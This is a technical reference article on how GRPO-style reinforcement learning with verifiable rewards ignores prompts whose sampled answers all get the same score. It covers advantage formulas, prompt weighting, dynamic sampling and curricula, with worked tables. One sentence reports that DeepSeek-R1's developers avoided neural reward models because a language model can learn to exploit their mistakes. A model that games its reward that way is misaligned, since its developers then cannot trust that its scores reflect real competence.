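# Hidden prompt selection in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

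## What happens when all answers to a prompt get the same score?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or code that has to pass a test suite. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program scores each one, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards the higher-scoring answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second neural network learns human preferences and scores the answers. *Tulu 3* kept that method's training objective but replaced the second network with a checking function.

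Many RLVR algorithms compare each answer with the other answers to the same problem. If all the answers get the same score, the reward provides no training signal for that problem. The scoring rule therefore determines which answers training favours and, less visibly, which problems the model learns from.

### Prompts, verifiers and pass rates

A *prompt* is the text the model responds to, here a problem statement. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

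A *verifier* is the program that marks an answer right (1) or wrong (0). For maths, it typically extracts the final result and compares it with a stored one, ignoring the reasoning. The comparison is difficult because the same number can be written in many ways. For their training system *DAPO* (2025), ByteDance and Tsinghua University used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the rewritten problem asks for a + b + c. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that verifiers still reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones.

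The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that the current model answers a given prompt correctly. It can only be estimated from sampled answers. Two correct answers in eight attempts, for example, suggest a pass rate near 25%, with a wide margin of error. Because p depends on the model as well as the problem, it can change during training.

### One step of GRPO

The side effect is easy to see in group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this algorithm as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO's baseline, an estimate of how much reward to expect, comes from a *critic*, a second network typically about as large as the model being trained. GRPO drops the critic, samples several answers to each prompt, and uses their average reward as the baseline.

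One step runs like this:

1. The algorithm draws a batch of prompts from the dataset, and the current model writes G answers to each. These G answers are the prompt's *group*. Shao and colleagues used G = 64, the *DAPO* team 16.
2. The verifier scores every answer, which gives the rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
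5. Every token in an answer takes on that answer's advantage. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range, commonly 20% either way.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

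### Two groups of eight, by hand

Suppose G = 8 and the verifier accepts two of the eight answers. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. A right answer is 0.75 above the mean and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. The squared distances average (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. Each right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. A group that contains different rewards, like this one, is a *mixed group*.

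The exact figures depend on whether the sum of the squared distances is divided by G or by G − 1. The calculation above divides by G, as does *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024, since updated). Code that divides by G − 1 would give +1.62 and −0.54. The scale of the marks makes no difference, because subtracting the mean removes any constant offset and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor. *DAPO* gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the same group still comes out at +1.73 and −0.58.

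Now suppose the verifier accepts all eight answers. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0. If the verifier rejects all eight, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0. In both cases the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that this is undefined and follows the standard implementations, which set the advantage to zero. Other implementations add a small positive constant δ to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that the advantage is still zero, because (c − c) / (0 + δ) = 0 for any shared reward c. A group whose answers all got the same reward is a *zero-variance group*.

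*ExTra* (2026) shows that when every advantage is zero, the reward-driven part of the objective is zero whatever the model's weights are. Because this part does not change with the weights, it gives no direction in which to move them, so further update steps on the same eight answers do not help.

Subtracting the mean is enough to remove the signal, even without dividing by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues describe REINFORCE leave-one-out, which compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the *other* answers in its group and does not divide by anything that varies. If all eight rewards are equal, the mean of the other seven is that same number, so the advantage is still zero. They also report that the training code for OLMo 3, an open model, leaves out the division and still filters zero-variance groups.

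Eight successes and eight failures have the same effect on the reward-driven update. If only one of the eight answers succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight under this convention, whether the model reasoned its way to the result or guessed.

### What a zero advantage does not switch off

Many training runs include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This is usually the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. PPO-based training from human feedback subtracts the penalty from the reward. Shao and colleagues instead added it directly to the loss, to keep the advantage simple to calculate. The penalty can therefore still change the model when all answers get the same score and the advantage is zero. *ExTra* states this exception explicitly.

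Wang and colleagues write out the gradient, which shows how large the exception is. Clipping aside, the push on each token is

ρ · A + β · (π_ref / π − 1)

Here ρ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model sampled it, β is the strength of the penalty, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model assign to the token. If π_ref = 0.6 and π = 0.8, the bracket is −0.25. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty contributes −0.01, a slight pull back towards the starting model. In a right answer from the mixed group above, the advantage alone would contribute about +1.73 for the same token, more than a hundred times as much. While the current model equals the starting model, the bracket is zero and the penalty contributes nothing.

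*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested what this residue does by itself. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, attempted problems from the MATH benchmark 512 times each, and the researchers then trained it only on 190 problems that it had solved either every time or never. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. The paper concludes that such problems mainly keep the model from changing. This result follows from the formula, and the test covers only one small model, so it mainly serves as a check on the algebra.

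An *entropy bonus* also acts independently of the advantage. This loss term favours spread-out token probabilities so that the model keeps producing varied answers. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that if many groups in a batch have zero advantage, the KL and entropy terms still apply to them and gain weight relative to the reward, which may make training less stable. The Skywork team therefore removes these zero-variance groups from its batches.

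Recipes differ in whether they use a KL term. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1 as recipes without one, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL as recipes that keep it. *LEEPS* (2026), a later method for choosing prompts, also omits the term by setting its coefficient, β, to zero. In a run with neither a KL term nor an entropy bonus, a zero-variance group contributes no gradient of its own. It can still take up space in the batch, and *DAPO* warns that such groups shrink the batch's gradient and make it more sensitive to noise.

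A model's answers to a prompt can also change when that prompt contributes nothing to training, because all prompts share one set of weights. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports an extreme case, in which a model was trained on a single geometry problem for which it had earned reward by printing the answer, 40, with no reasoning. Over 58 steps, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of different problems, fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

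Updates from other prompts can help as well as harm. A prompt whose eight answers all fail at one step may later get a mix of right and wrong answers, after those updates have improved the model. Wang and colleagues report that SRPO keeps all-wrong prompts in the pool for this reason and drops only the all-right ones. "Zero-variance" therefore describes one group of answers at one step, and the same prompt can move in and out of that state during a run.

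### From a corner case to a standard problem

*DeepSeekMath* hardly faced this problem because its rewards came from a trained reward model. Such a model's scores are usually decimals, so 64 answers will seldom all get exactly the same one. Ties became common when developers paired GRPO with verifiers that give only two possible scores. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, made this pairing famous. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers first trained a forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with only rule-based rewards. They avoided neural reward models because a language model can learn to exploit their mistakes. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, they used only rule-based rewards in the reasoning stage, and added neural reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final stage.

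*DAPO* reported that the number of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training, so fewer prompts in each batch had any effect. Its remedy was dynamic sampling, which discards groups of answers with identical scores and draws more prompts until the batch is full. *COPO* (2025) reported that training stalls when a model has mastered the easy problems but cannot solve the hard ones in the few attempts it gets, because the answers to each problem then all get the same score.

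By 2026, papers mention the effect as something readers already know. Wang and colleagues call it a "known degenerate case", and *EP-GRPO* (2026) calls it a "critical failure mode" and reviews a range of remedies. Some predict which prompts will be uninformative and skip them before the model generates any answers. Others keep the group and build a substitute advantage, for instance from the model's uncertainty at each token. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports the same problem when training models to use software tools. *SCOPE-RL* defines a statistic for it, the fraction of prompts whose group contains any variation in reward. Papers disagree somewhat about the remedy, and *COPO* argues that answers with zero advantage are still valuable and should be used in training.

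### Same dataset, different lessons

Most of these papers treat zero-variance groups as an efficiency problem, because the model spends computing time on answers that yield no signal. These groups also make it harder to compare training methods. Two runs can share a dataset and a starting model and still learn from different prompts, because different prompts produce mixed groups in each. The runs then differ in *effective prompt coverage*, meaning which prompts contributed to a run's updates and with what weight. If one model does better on unfamiliar problems, the cause may be its reward, the prompts it learned from, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the final scores. *SAGE* (2026) calls this problem "method-dependent prompt selection" and guards against it by filtering the prompts once, before any training starts, using answers from a single reference model. Every method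 in the comparison then gets the same subset, with the same number of answer groups and training steps. This guarantees that all the methods see the same prompts, but not that they keep learning from the same ones, because the models diverge as soon as training begins and each then has its own pass rate on every prompt.

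## How much does each prompt count in training?

How often a prompt produces a mixed group depends on two numbers, its pass rate p and the group size G.

### The chance of a mixed group

The G answers are independent draws from the same model. The chance that all of them are right is therefore p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G, and the chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)^G. Every other outcome is a mixed group, so

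P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form. The formula treats success and failure alike, so a prompt the model solves 1% of the time has the same chance as one it solves 99% of the time.

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.062 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.077 | 0.149 | 0.474 |
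| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.337 | 0.560 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.570 | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At very low pass rates the chance is roughly G × p, so doubling the group size nearly doubles it. At p = 0.5 the chance is already close to 1 with eight answers, so adding more hardly changes it.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of the problems would give no signal with eight answers per group, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. As a check, they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts and got 43%.

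Llama-3.1-8B never solved 4.0% of these problems and always solved 7.2%. Bay and Yearick conclude that no group size can help with these 11.2%. Their conclusion is a little too strong, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1% goes unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time.

### A pool of 1,000 prompts

Take an invented dataset of 1,000 prompts. The model never solves 300 of them, solves 200 one time in twenty, solves 200 half the time, and solves the last 300 almost always. One pass through the dataset gives these expected numbers of mixed groups:

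| Prompts | Pass rate | Mixed groups at G = 8 | Share | Mixed groups at G = 64 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 67 | 23% | 192 | 36% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 198 | 69% | 200 | 37% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 23 | 8% | 142 | 27% |
| **1,000** | | **289** | | **535** | |

With eight answers per prompt, the model learns nothing from 711 of the 1,000 prompts on this pass, and the 200 middle prompts supply 69% of the mixed groups, those with both right and wrong answers. With 64 answers per prompt, the middle prompts' share falls to 37%. Group size therefore affects which problems the model learns from, as well as how much computing the training needs.

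### The case against calling this a distortion

There is a good argument that the algorithm is working properly even though it doesn't treat all 1,000 prompts alike.

This derivation assumes that the algorithm subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, that the answers come from the current model, that no clipping applies, and that the loss does not divide by answer length. The *score* of answer i, written s_i, is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make that answer more likely. The gradient of the pass rate p, written ∇p, is the direction that raises p fastest. The average update for a prompt then follows in three steps.

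1. Subtracting the group mean is almost the same as subtracting b_i, the mean reward of the *other* answers. Bay and Yearick prove that r_i − mean = ((G − 1)/G) × (r_i − b_i).
2. The baseline b_i does not depend on answer i, and scores average to zero over the model's own answers because probabilities always sum to one. The product b_i × s_i therefore averages to zero as well.
3. The product r_i × s_i averages to ∇p. This is the basic result behind REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family.

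Together these give

expected update = ((G − 1)/G) × ∇p

The factor is 7/8 for every prompt when groups have eight responses. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives a general formula for updates of this kind, which gives the same constant for the mean-only baseline.

This average already includes the zero-variance groups. At p = 0.05, two thirds of the groups contribute nothing, and each group in the mixed third contributes about three times the average. An algorithm that computed the gradient of the average pass rate exactly, without sampling, would also barely move on a prompt with a pass rate near zero, because ∇p is tiny there. On this view, the selection follows from maximising the average pass rate.

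The argument is correct, and "distortion" is the wrong word for a mean-only baseline, but the argument's conditions rarely hold for a whole run. *DAPO*, for example, made 16 weight updates from each batch of answers, and only the first of them used answers from the current model. The argument also describes averages, whereas a run uses each prompt a limited number of times. If a prompt's pass rate stays at 0.99, it has a 45% chance of giving no mixed group in ten passes at G = 8. Of the 300 easy prompts in the pool, about 166 would contribute during those ten passes, and a second run would draw a different set of about the same size.

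The argument does not make runs of different methods comparable, mainly because ∇p depends on the current model. Two runs can each optimize their own objective correctly and still increasingly differ in which prompts they learn from.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and this does change the objective. Bay and Yearick show how with an exact formula for one group. Let k be the number of right answers and let D be the *contrast*, the average score of the right answers minus the average score of the wrong ones. The group's standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G, and the updates are

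- with the division: σ × D
- without the division: σ² × D

In a group of eight, σ is 0.5 when half the answers are right and 0.33 when only one is. Dividing by σ raises the weight of the group with one right answer from 44% of the evenly split group's weight (0.109 against 0.25) to 66%. The division therefore shifts weight towards groups in which one outcome is rare.

Davis and Recht show that, for large groups, the algorithm maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the pass rate p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05. An extra percentage point of pass rate therefore raises the objective more than twice as much on a prompt with a 5% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate.

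They see no reason to prefer this function, or any other, to the plain pass rate. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt every time, so a flexible enough model would eventually reach the same result with either. They concede that the practical effect is hard to guess when a dataset contains many questions. Real runs stop long before every prompt is solved, so the path training takes affects the final model.

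### Two descriptions of the same weight

Two papers appear to contradict each other on how GRPO weights questions that are too easy or too hard. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards, argues that this division gives such questions *higher* weight. In *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO gives them disproportionately *small* weights.

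Both are right, because they attach the weight to different things. The first weight, 1/√(p(1 − p)), multiplies the pass-rate gradient ∇p. The second, √(p(1 − p)), multiplies the contrast D between right and wrong answers. To convert one into the other, note that ∇p is p times the average score of a right answer. Because all scores average to zero, the right and wrong answers' scores must balance, and a line of algebra gives

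∇p = p(1 − p) × D

Multiplying 1/√(p(1 − p)) by p(1 − p) gives √(p(1 − p)). The same conversion turns Dr. GRPO's constant weight on ∇p into a weight of p(1 − p) on D. Bay and Yearick can therefore call Dr. GRPO's difficulty weight flat, while *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes it as focusing on problems of medium difficulty.

These formulas assume very large groups. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, give the exact version for any group size, and at G = 8 the difference is large:

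| Pass rate | Weight on ∇p, large groups | Weight on ∇p, G = 8 | Weight on D, large groups | Weight on D, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 2.61 | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 4.59 | 2.47 | 0.218 | 0.117 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 0.300 | 0.209 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0.500 | 0.464 |

In the large-group formula, the weight on ∇p grows without limit as the pass rate p approaches zero. With groups of eight, it levels off at √7, about 2.65, because most groups at low pass rates contain no right answer to reinforce. A prompt at p = 0.01 therefore gets 1.4 times the weight of a prompt at p = 0.5, compared with five times under the large-group formula.

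Bay and Yearick find the same gap on Big-Math. They measured the share of the total weight on D that falls on problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the large-group limit, the division raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. When they simulated training at G = 8, starting from Big-Math's pass rates, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Each simulated prompt had its own single adjustable parameter, so the simulation tests the formula but omits how prompts affect one another in a real model.

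Li and colleagues believe the small weights slow learning. They argue that a question solved once in ten tries is a chance to improve that the algorithm should use. When they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the weight, the share of questions it always solved was higher than with standard GRPO, and the share it never solved was lower. However, the weight never exceeds 0.5, so removing it at least doubles every update unless the optimiser scales the updates back down. Part of the gain may therefore come from larger updates.

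They also write that Dr. GRPO mitigates the imbalance, but their own formula makes this doubtful. Measured on D, Dr. GRPO concentrates more than GRPO does on prompts with p near 0.5. At p = 0.1, GRPO gives the contrast 60% of the weight it has at p = 0.5, while Dr. GRPO gives it 36%.

The weight on D is more useful for working out which prompts shaped a model, because it describes how strongly each prompt affected the updates to the model's parameters. The weight on ∇p shows the objective the algorithm optimises.

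### Changing the weights on purpose

F-GRPO, a method from Plyusov and colleagues, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − k/G)^γ, which shrinks the update when most answers are right. With γ = 0.5, their recommended starting value, the large-group weight on D peaks at a pass rate of one third instead of one half.

Their reason concerns selection *within* a prompt. A problem may have a common right solution and a rare one, and a mixed group can easily contain only the common one. If the rare solution makes up a fraction τ of all answers, the chance that a group is mixed and misses it is

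(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that no answer in the group uses the rare solution. The other two subtract the groups that are all right or all wrong. For p = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the whole expression equals 0.45 at G = 2, 0.71 at G = 4, 0.66 at G = 8 and 0.19 at G = 32. Very small groups often give no update, and large groups usually include the rare solution. Groups of four to eight, which are common and take little compute, are the most likely to reinforce the usual solution alone.

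Qwen2.5-7B was trained with several group sizes and evaluated on pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The out-of-distribution tests covered instruction following, logic puzzles and science questions.

| Method | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | OOD pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, G = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
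| GRPO, G = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, G = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 |
| GRPO, G = 8, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| F-GRPO, G = 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

The dip at G = 8 fits the formula, although Plyusov and colleagues caution that the formula cannot predict where the dip should fall in a real model. F-GRPO shrinks advantages on average, so as a control they also ran plain GRPO with a learning rate lowered to match (fourth row). This recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained on maths pass@256, so most of that gain seems to come from smaller steps. On the OOD tests it recovered only 2.0 of 7.4 points, so the weighting itself may explain more of the gain there.

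### The selected prompts change during training

If the model improves, the pass rate in the pool of 1,000 might rise from 0.5 to 0.99 on the 200 coin-flip prompts and from 0.05 to 0.5 on the 200 hard ones, and stay the same on the rest. One pass at G = 8 would then give about 237 mixed groups instead of 289. The formerly hard prompts would supply 84% of them, up from 23%, and the former coin-flip prompts, which used to supply most of them, would supply few. If the 300 unsolved prompts then reached a pass rate of just 1%, they would add another 23 mixed groups.

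*DAPO* plotted a rise in fully solved prompts, which shows this process in a real run. Bay and Yearick tried to reproduce that curve from the formula by moving Big-Math's pass rates towards mastery and averaging p^32, the chance of 32 right answers in a row. Their curve, with one adjustable timescale, explains 92% of the variation in the plotted one. A generic levelling-off curve with two adjustable numbers explains 98%, so, as Bay and Yearick acknowledge, the fit shows only that the formula is compatible with the data.

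Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on *DAPO*'s maths problems with 16 answers per prompt, and called a prompt *mastered* when all 16 were right. Mastered prompts grew to about a quarter of each batch. One step after the model mastered a group of prompts, its accuracy on them had fallen to about 95%. They attribute the drop to drift caused by updates from other prompts.

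Drift is plausible, but some of the drop would appear even if the model had not changed, because a model can answer a prompt correctly 16 times in a row with a pass rate below 1. With a pass rate of 0.95, this happens 44% of the time, and the model still averages 95% on later attempts. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same model would average 17/18, or 94%, on a second try at prompts it had just answered correctly 16 out of 16 times. Real pass rates bunch near 1, which makes this effect smaller, so it probably does not account for the whole drop. Sampling a second set of answers before the update would separate the two causes.

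The proposed remedy, MCPO, has two parts. One is a penalty on mastered prompts that applies when an update moves a token's log-probability by more than 0.01. The other keeps the weight on D at 0.5 for every mixed group with more than half its answers right. The table compares MCPO's pass@1 with that of plain DAPO on three maths competitions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
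| DAPO | 40.0 | 30.8 | 84.4 |
| Reweighting only | 40.4 | 31.7 | 84.1 |
| Penalty only | 44.2 | 33.8 | 86.3 |
| Both | 44.6 | 33.3 | 86.6 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the penalty. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each attempted eight times, so the reweighting's improvement amounts to one more correct answer out of 240. The penalty's gain of 4.2 points amounts to ten more correct answers, which is more convincing but still a small number.

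MCPO and F-GRPO also change GRPO's weights in opposite directions. At a pass rate of 0.9, GRPO's large-group weight on D is 0.30. MCPO raises it to 0.50, and F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.09. Both have reported gains over their baselines, so a benchmark gain from reweighting is weak evidence about which prompts should get more weight.

### Two ways to measure effective prompt coverage

Comparing runs requires putting numbers on effective prompt coverage. The two definitions below are this reference's own.

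*Distinct coverage* is the number of different prompts that produced at least one mixed group during the run. It is easy to log, but it counts a prompt that contributed once the same as one that contributed at every pass.

The *effective number of prompts* takes the weights into account. For each prompt q, take the average absolute advantage of its group each time the prompt appears, and add these up over the run to get w_q. With right-or-wrong rewards, this average is 2σ for GRPO and 2σ² for Dr. GRPO. Then

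N_eff = (Σ w_q)² / Σ (w_q²)

N_eff is 300 if 300 prompts contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, and 1 if a single prompt has all the weight. Survey statisticians use the same formula, known as Kish's effective sample size, for samples in which some people count more than others.

The two measures soon separate. These are the approximate values for the pool of 1,000, with GRPO, G = 8 and pass rates that stay fixed:

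| Passes through the pool | Distinct coverage | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 289 | 281 |
| 10 | 562 | 328 |
| Very many | 700 | 334 |

Every prompt with a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1 eventually contributes at least once, so the number of distinct prompts that contribute rises to 700. The effective number of prompts stays near 330 because the 200 coin-flip prompts still supply about three quarters of the weight. Under Dr. GRPO, it would settle at about 301.

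The effective number is an approximation because it ignores clipping and the length of D, which differs between prompts. Measuring each prompt's actual gradient would fix both problems but take more computation. The effective number also doesn't show which prompts had the most weight. Two runs can both have an effective number of 300 with almost no prompts in common, so comparing them requires the list of weights as well.

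## What do dynamic sampling and pass-rate curricula change?

Zero-variance groups add nothing to the reward-driven update, so replacing them with mixed groups doesn't change the balance between prompts in a single update from a fixed model. Over a whole run, the replacement has side effects. Many later methods also drop some mixed groups or skip prompts before the model has answered them, which changes how much each prompt counts.

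### Dynamic sampling step by step

The *DAPO* team's version fills each batch like this:

1. The program draws some prompts from the dataset, and the current model writes G answers to each.
2. The verifier scores every answer.
3. The program discards each group whose answers are all right or all wrong and puts the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds too few groups for a full batch, the program returns to step 1 and draws more prompts. The model's weights do not change in the meantime.
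5. Once the buffer is full, the program calculates the advantages and updates the model.

The team started with GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and built its system by adding one change at a time. It measured accuracy on AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + a looser upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + a penalty for overlong answers | 41 |
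| + averaging the loss over tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brings the largest gain, eight points. But each row of the table keeps all the changes above it, so the team tested dynamic sampling only in combination with the other four changes, and its effect alone could be larger or smaller. The team also reports a single score per recipe, with no spread across repeated training runs.

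### Why refilling keeps the relative weights

Suppose the model stays fixed while the batch fills up, and the program draws all N prompts in the dataset equally often. Suppose also that the loss is an average over the prompts in the batch, with no KL term or entropy bonus. For prompt q, let m_q be the chance of a mixed group, given by the formula in the previous section, and let h_q be the average update from a mixed group. P(mixed) is the average of m_q over the dataset.

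1. Without refilling, each place in the batch goes to prompt q with probability 1/N. The prompt contributes h_q on average if its group is mixed and zero if it isn't. The expected contribution of one place is therefore (1/N) × Σ m_q h_q.
2. With refilling, only mixed groups get a place. The chance that a given place goes to prompt q is its share of all mixed groups, m_q / (N × P(mixed)).
3. The expected contribution of one place is now Σ m_q h_q / (N × P(mixed)).

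The third expression is the first one divided by P(mixed):

expected update with refilling = expected update without refilling / P(mixed)

Refilling multiplies every prompt's term by the same factor, so the prompts' relative weights don't change. In the invented pool of 1,000 prompts, P(mixed) is 0.289 at G = 8, so the factor is 1/0.289, or 3.46. The coin-flip prompts supply 69% of the mixed groups with or without refilling.

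The result no longer holds if the loss includes a KL term, because discarding a zero-variance group also discards its KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the starting model. DAPO has no KL term, but it averages its loss over tokens. If that average covers every token in the batch, discarding a group also removes its tokens from the denominator. The scaling factor then depends on how many tokens the discarded groups contained, but it is still the same for every prompt in a batch.

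### What refilling does change

Without refilling, a batch of 100 prompts from the same pool of 1,000 contains about 29 mixed groups: 20 from coin-flip prompts, seven from hard ones and two from easy ones. Refilling raises the total to 100 in the same proportions, but the model has to attempt about 346 prompts and write nearly 2,800 answers instead of 800.

The update averages over about 3.46 times as many useful groups, so it is less noisy. If most of the noise comes from random differences between groups, the noise falls relative to the average update by a factor of √3.46, about 1.9. The number of useful groups also stops varying from batch to batch.

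The average update is also 3.46 times as large. How far this moves the model depends on the optimiser. *DAPO* used AdamW, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size, so a constant factor mostly cancels. The reduction in noise remains and lets the model move more steadily in one direction. The factor also grows during training. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 20% of prompts still gave mixed groups late in a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At that rate, dynamic sampling multiplies the average update by about five, and the model has to write about five times as many answers per step.

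Refilling also speeds up the run's progress through the dataset. DAPO's dataset has about 17,000 prompts and each batch holds 512, so one pass takes 33 steps if the program discards no groups, 17 if it discards half and fewer than seven if it discards 80%. In the pool of 1,000, ten steps of 100 prompts make one pass without refilling, and 289 distinct prompts produce a mixed group. With refilling, ten steps make almost three and a half passes, and about 420 distinct prompts produce at least one mixed group, even if the pass rates stay fixed.

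Larger, less noisy steps change later pass rates, so even if the weights are equal at each fixed model, effective prompt coverage over a run can differ considerably.

This makes the eight-point gain harder to interpret. An unfiltered run could get nearly the same updates if its batch were large enough to contain as many mixed groups and its step size were adjusted to match. The *DAPO* ablation doesn't include such a run, so it can't show whether discarding the other groups has any effect beyond that of sampling more answers.

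*DAPO* reports that the extra answers hardly lengthened training, because a system that generates a whole batch at once has to wait for the longest answers at every step anyway, and because the model needed fewer steps to converge. But in tests by Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, generating the answers took 192 seconds per step with DAPO, compared with 104 with GRPO. Over 1,000 steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DAPO used 905 GPU hours and GRPO 528.

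### Narrower limits

A program that already measures pass rates and discards the extremes can easily tighten its limits. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) tightens the limit on easy prompts. The method drops the advantage formula and instead trains the model to prefer each top-scoring answer in a group to the rest. A group of eight enters the batch only if at most half its answers are top-scoring. If more than 80% are, the program removes the prompt for the rest of the run.

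This table shows what share of the groups in the batch comes from each type of prompt, for the pool of 1,000 at G = 8. The last row assumes a perfect predictor that skips every prompt with a pass rate outside 0.2 to 0.8, a rule from Zhao and colleagues' method, described below.

| Rule | 200 prompts at p = 0.05 | 200 at p = 0.5 | 300 at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixed group | 23% | 69% | 8% |
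| One to four right answers | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| True pass rate from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The first row applies with or without refilling. Under the second rule, easy prompts get no weight and hard prompts get 50% more. Under the third, only one type of prompt remains. All three rules discard zero-variance groups, and a paper could describe any of them as "filtering uninformative prompts".

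At least under GRPO and for the first update from a batch, the half-right limit changes the size of a prompt's average update but not its direction, because the contrast D between right and wrong answers has the same average whether a group contains two right answers or six. The limit therefore changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others.

Permanent removal depends partly on luck. A prompt is removed when more than 80% of its eight answers are correct, which means at least seven. A prompt with a pass rate of exactly 0.5 has a 3.5% chance of reaching that threshold on each pass, so about 30% of such prompts would be removed over ten passes, even though they are the most likely to produce a mix of correct and incorrect answers. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.8 has a 50% chance of removal on its first pass. Permanent removal also relies on the model keeping what it has learned,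 but Liao and colleagues saw accuracy slip on prompts their model had just mastered.

Read literally, ReNCE's published algorithm can mark an unsolved prompt as mastered and delete it. An answer scores 1 if it is right, 0.1 if it is wrong but in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The 80% rule counts the answers that share the group's *highest* score, so if all eight answers are wrong but correctly formatted, all eight count because they share the highest score of 0.1. Zhang and Stratos describe the opposite behaviour, in which prompts that are too hard early on come back later, so their code may well treat this case differently.

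They tested the half-right limit on Qwen3-4B, both with their own method and with DAPO. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Method | Every mixed group | At most half right |
|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| DAPO | 61.8 | 61.5 |

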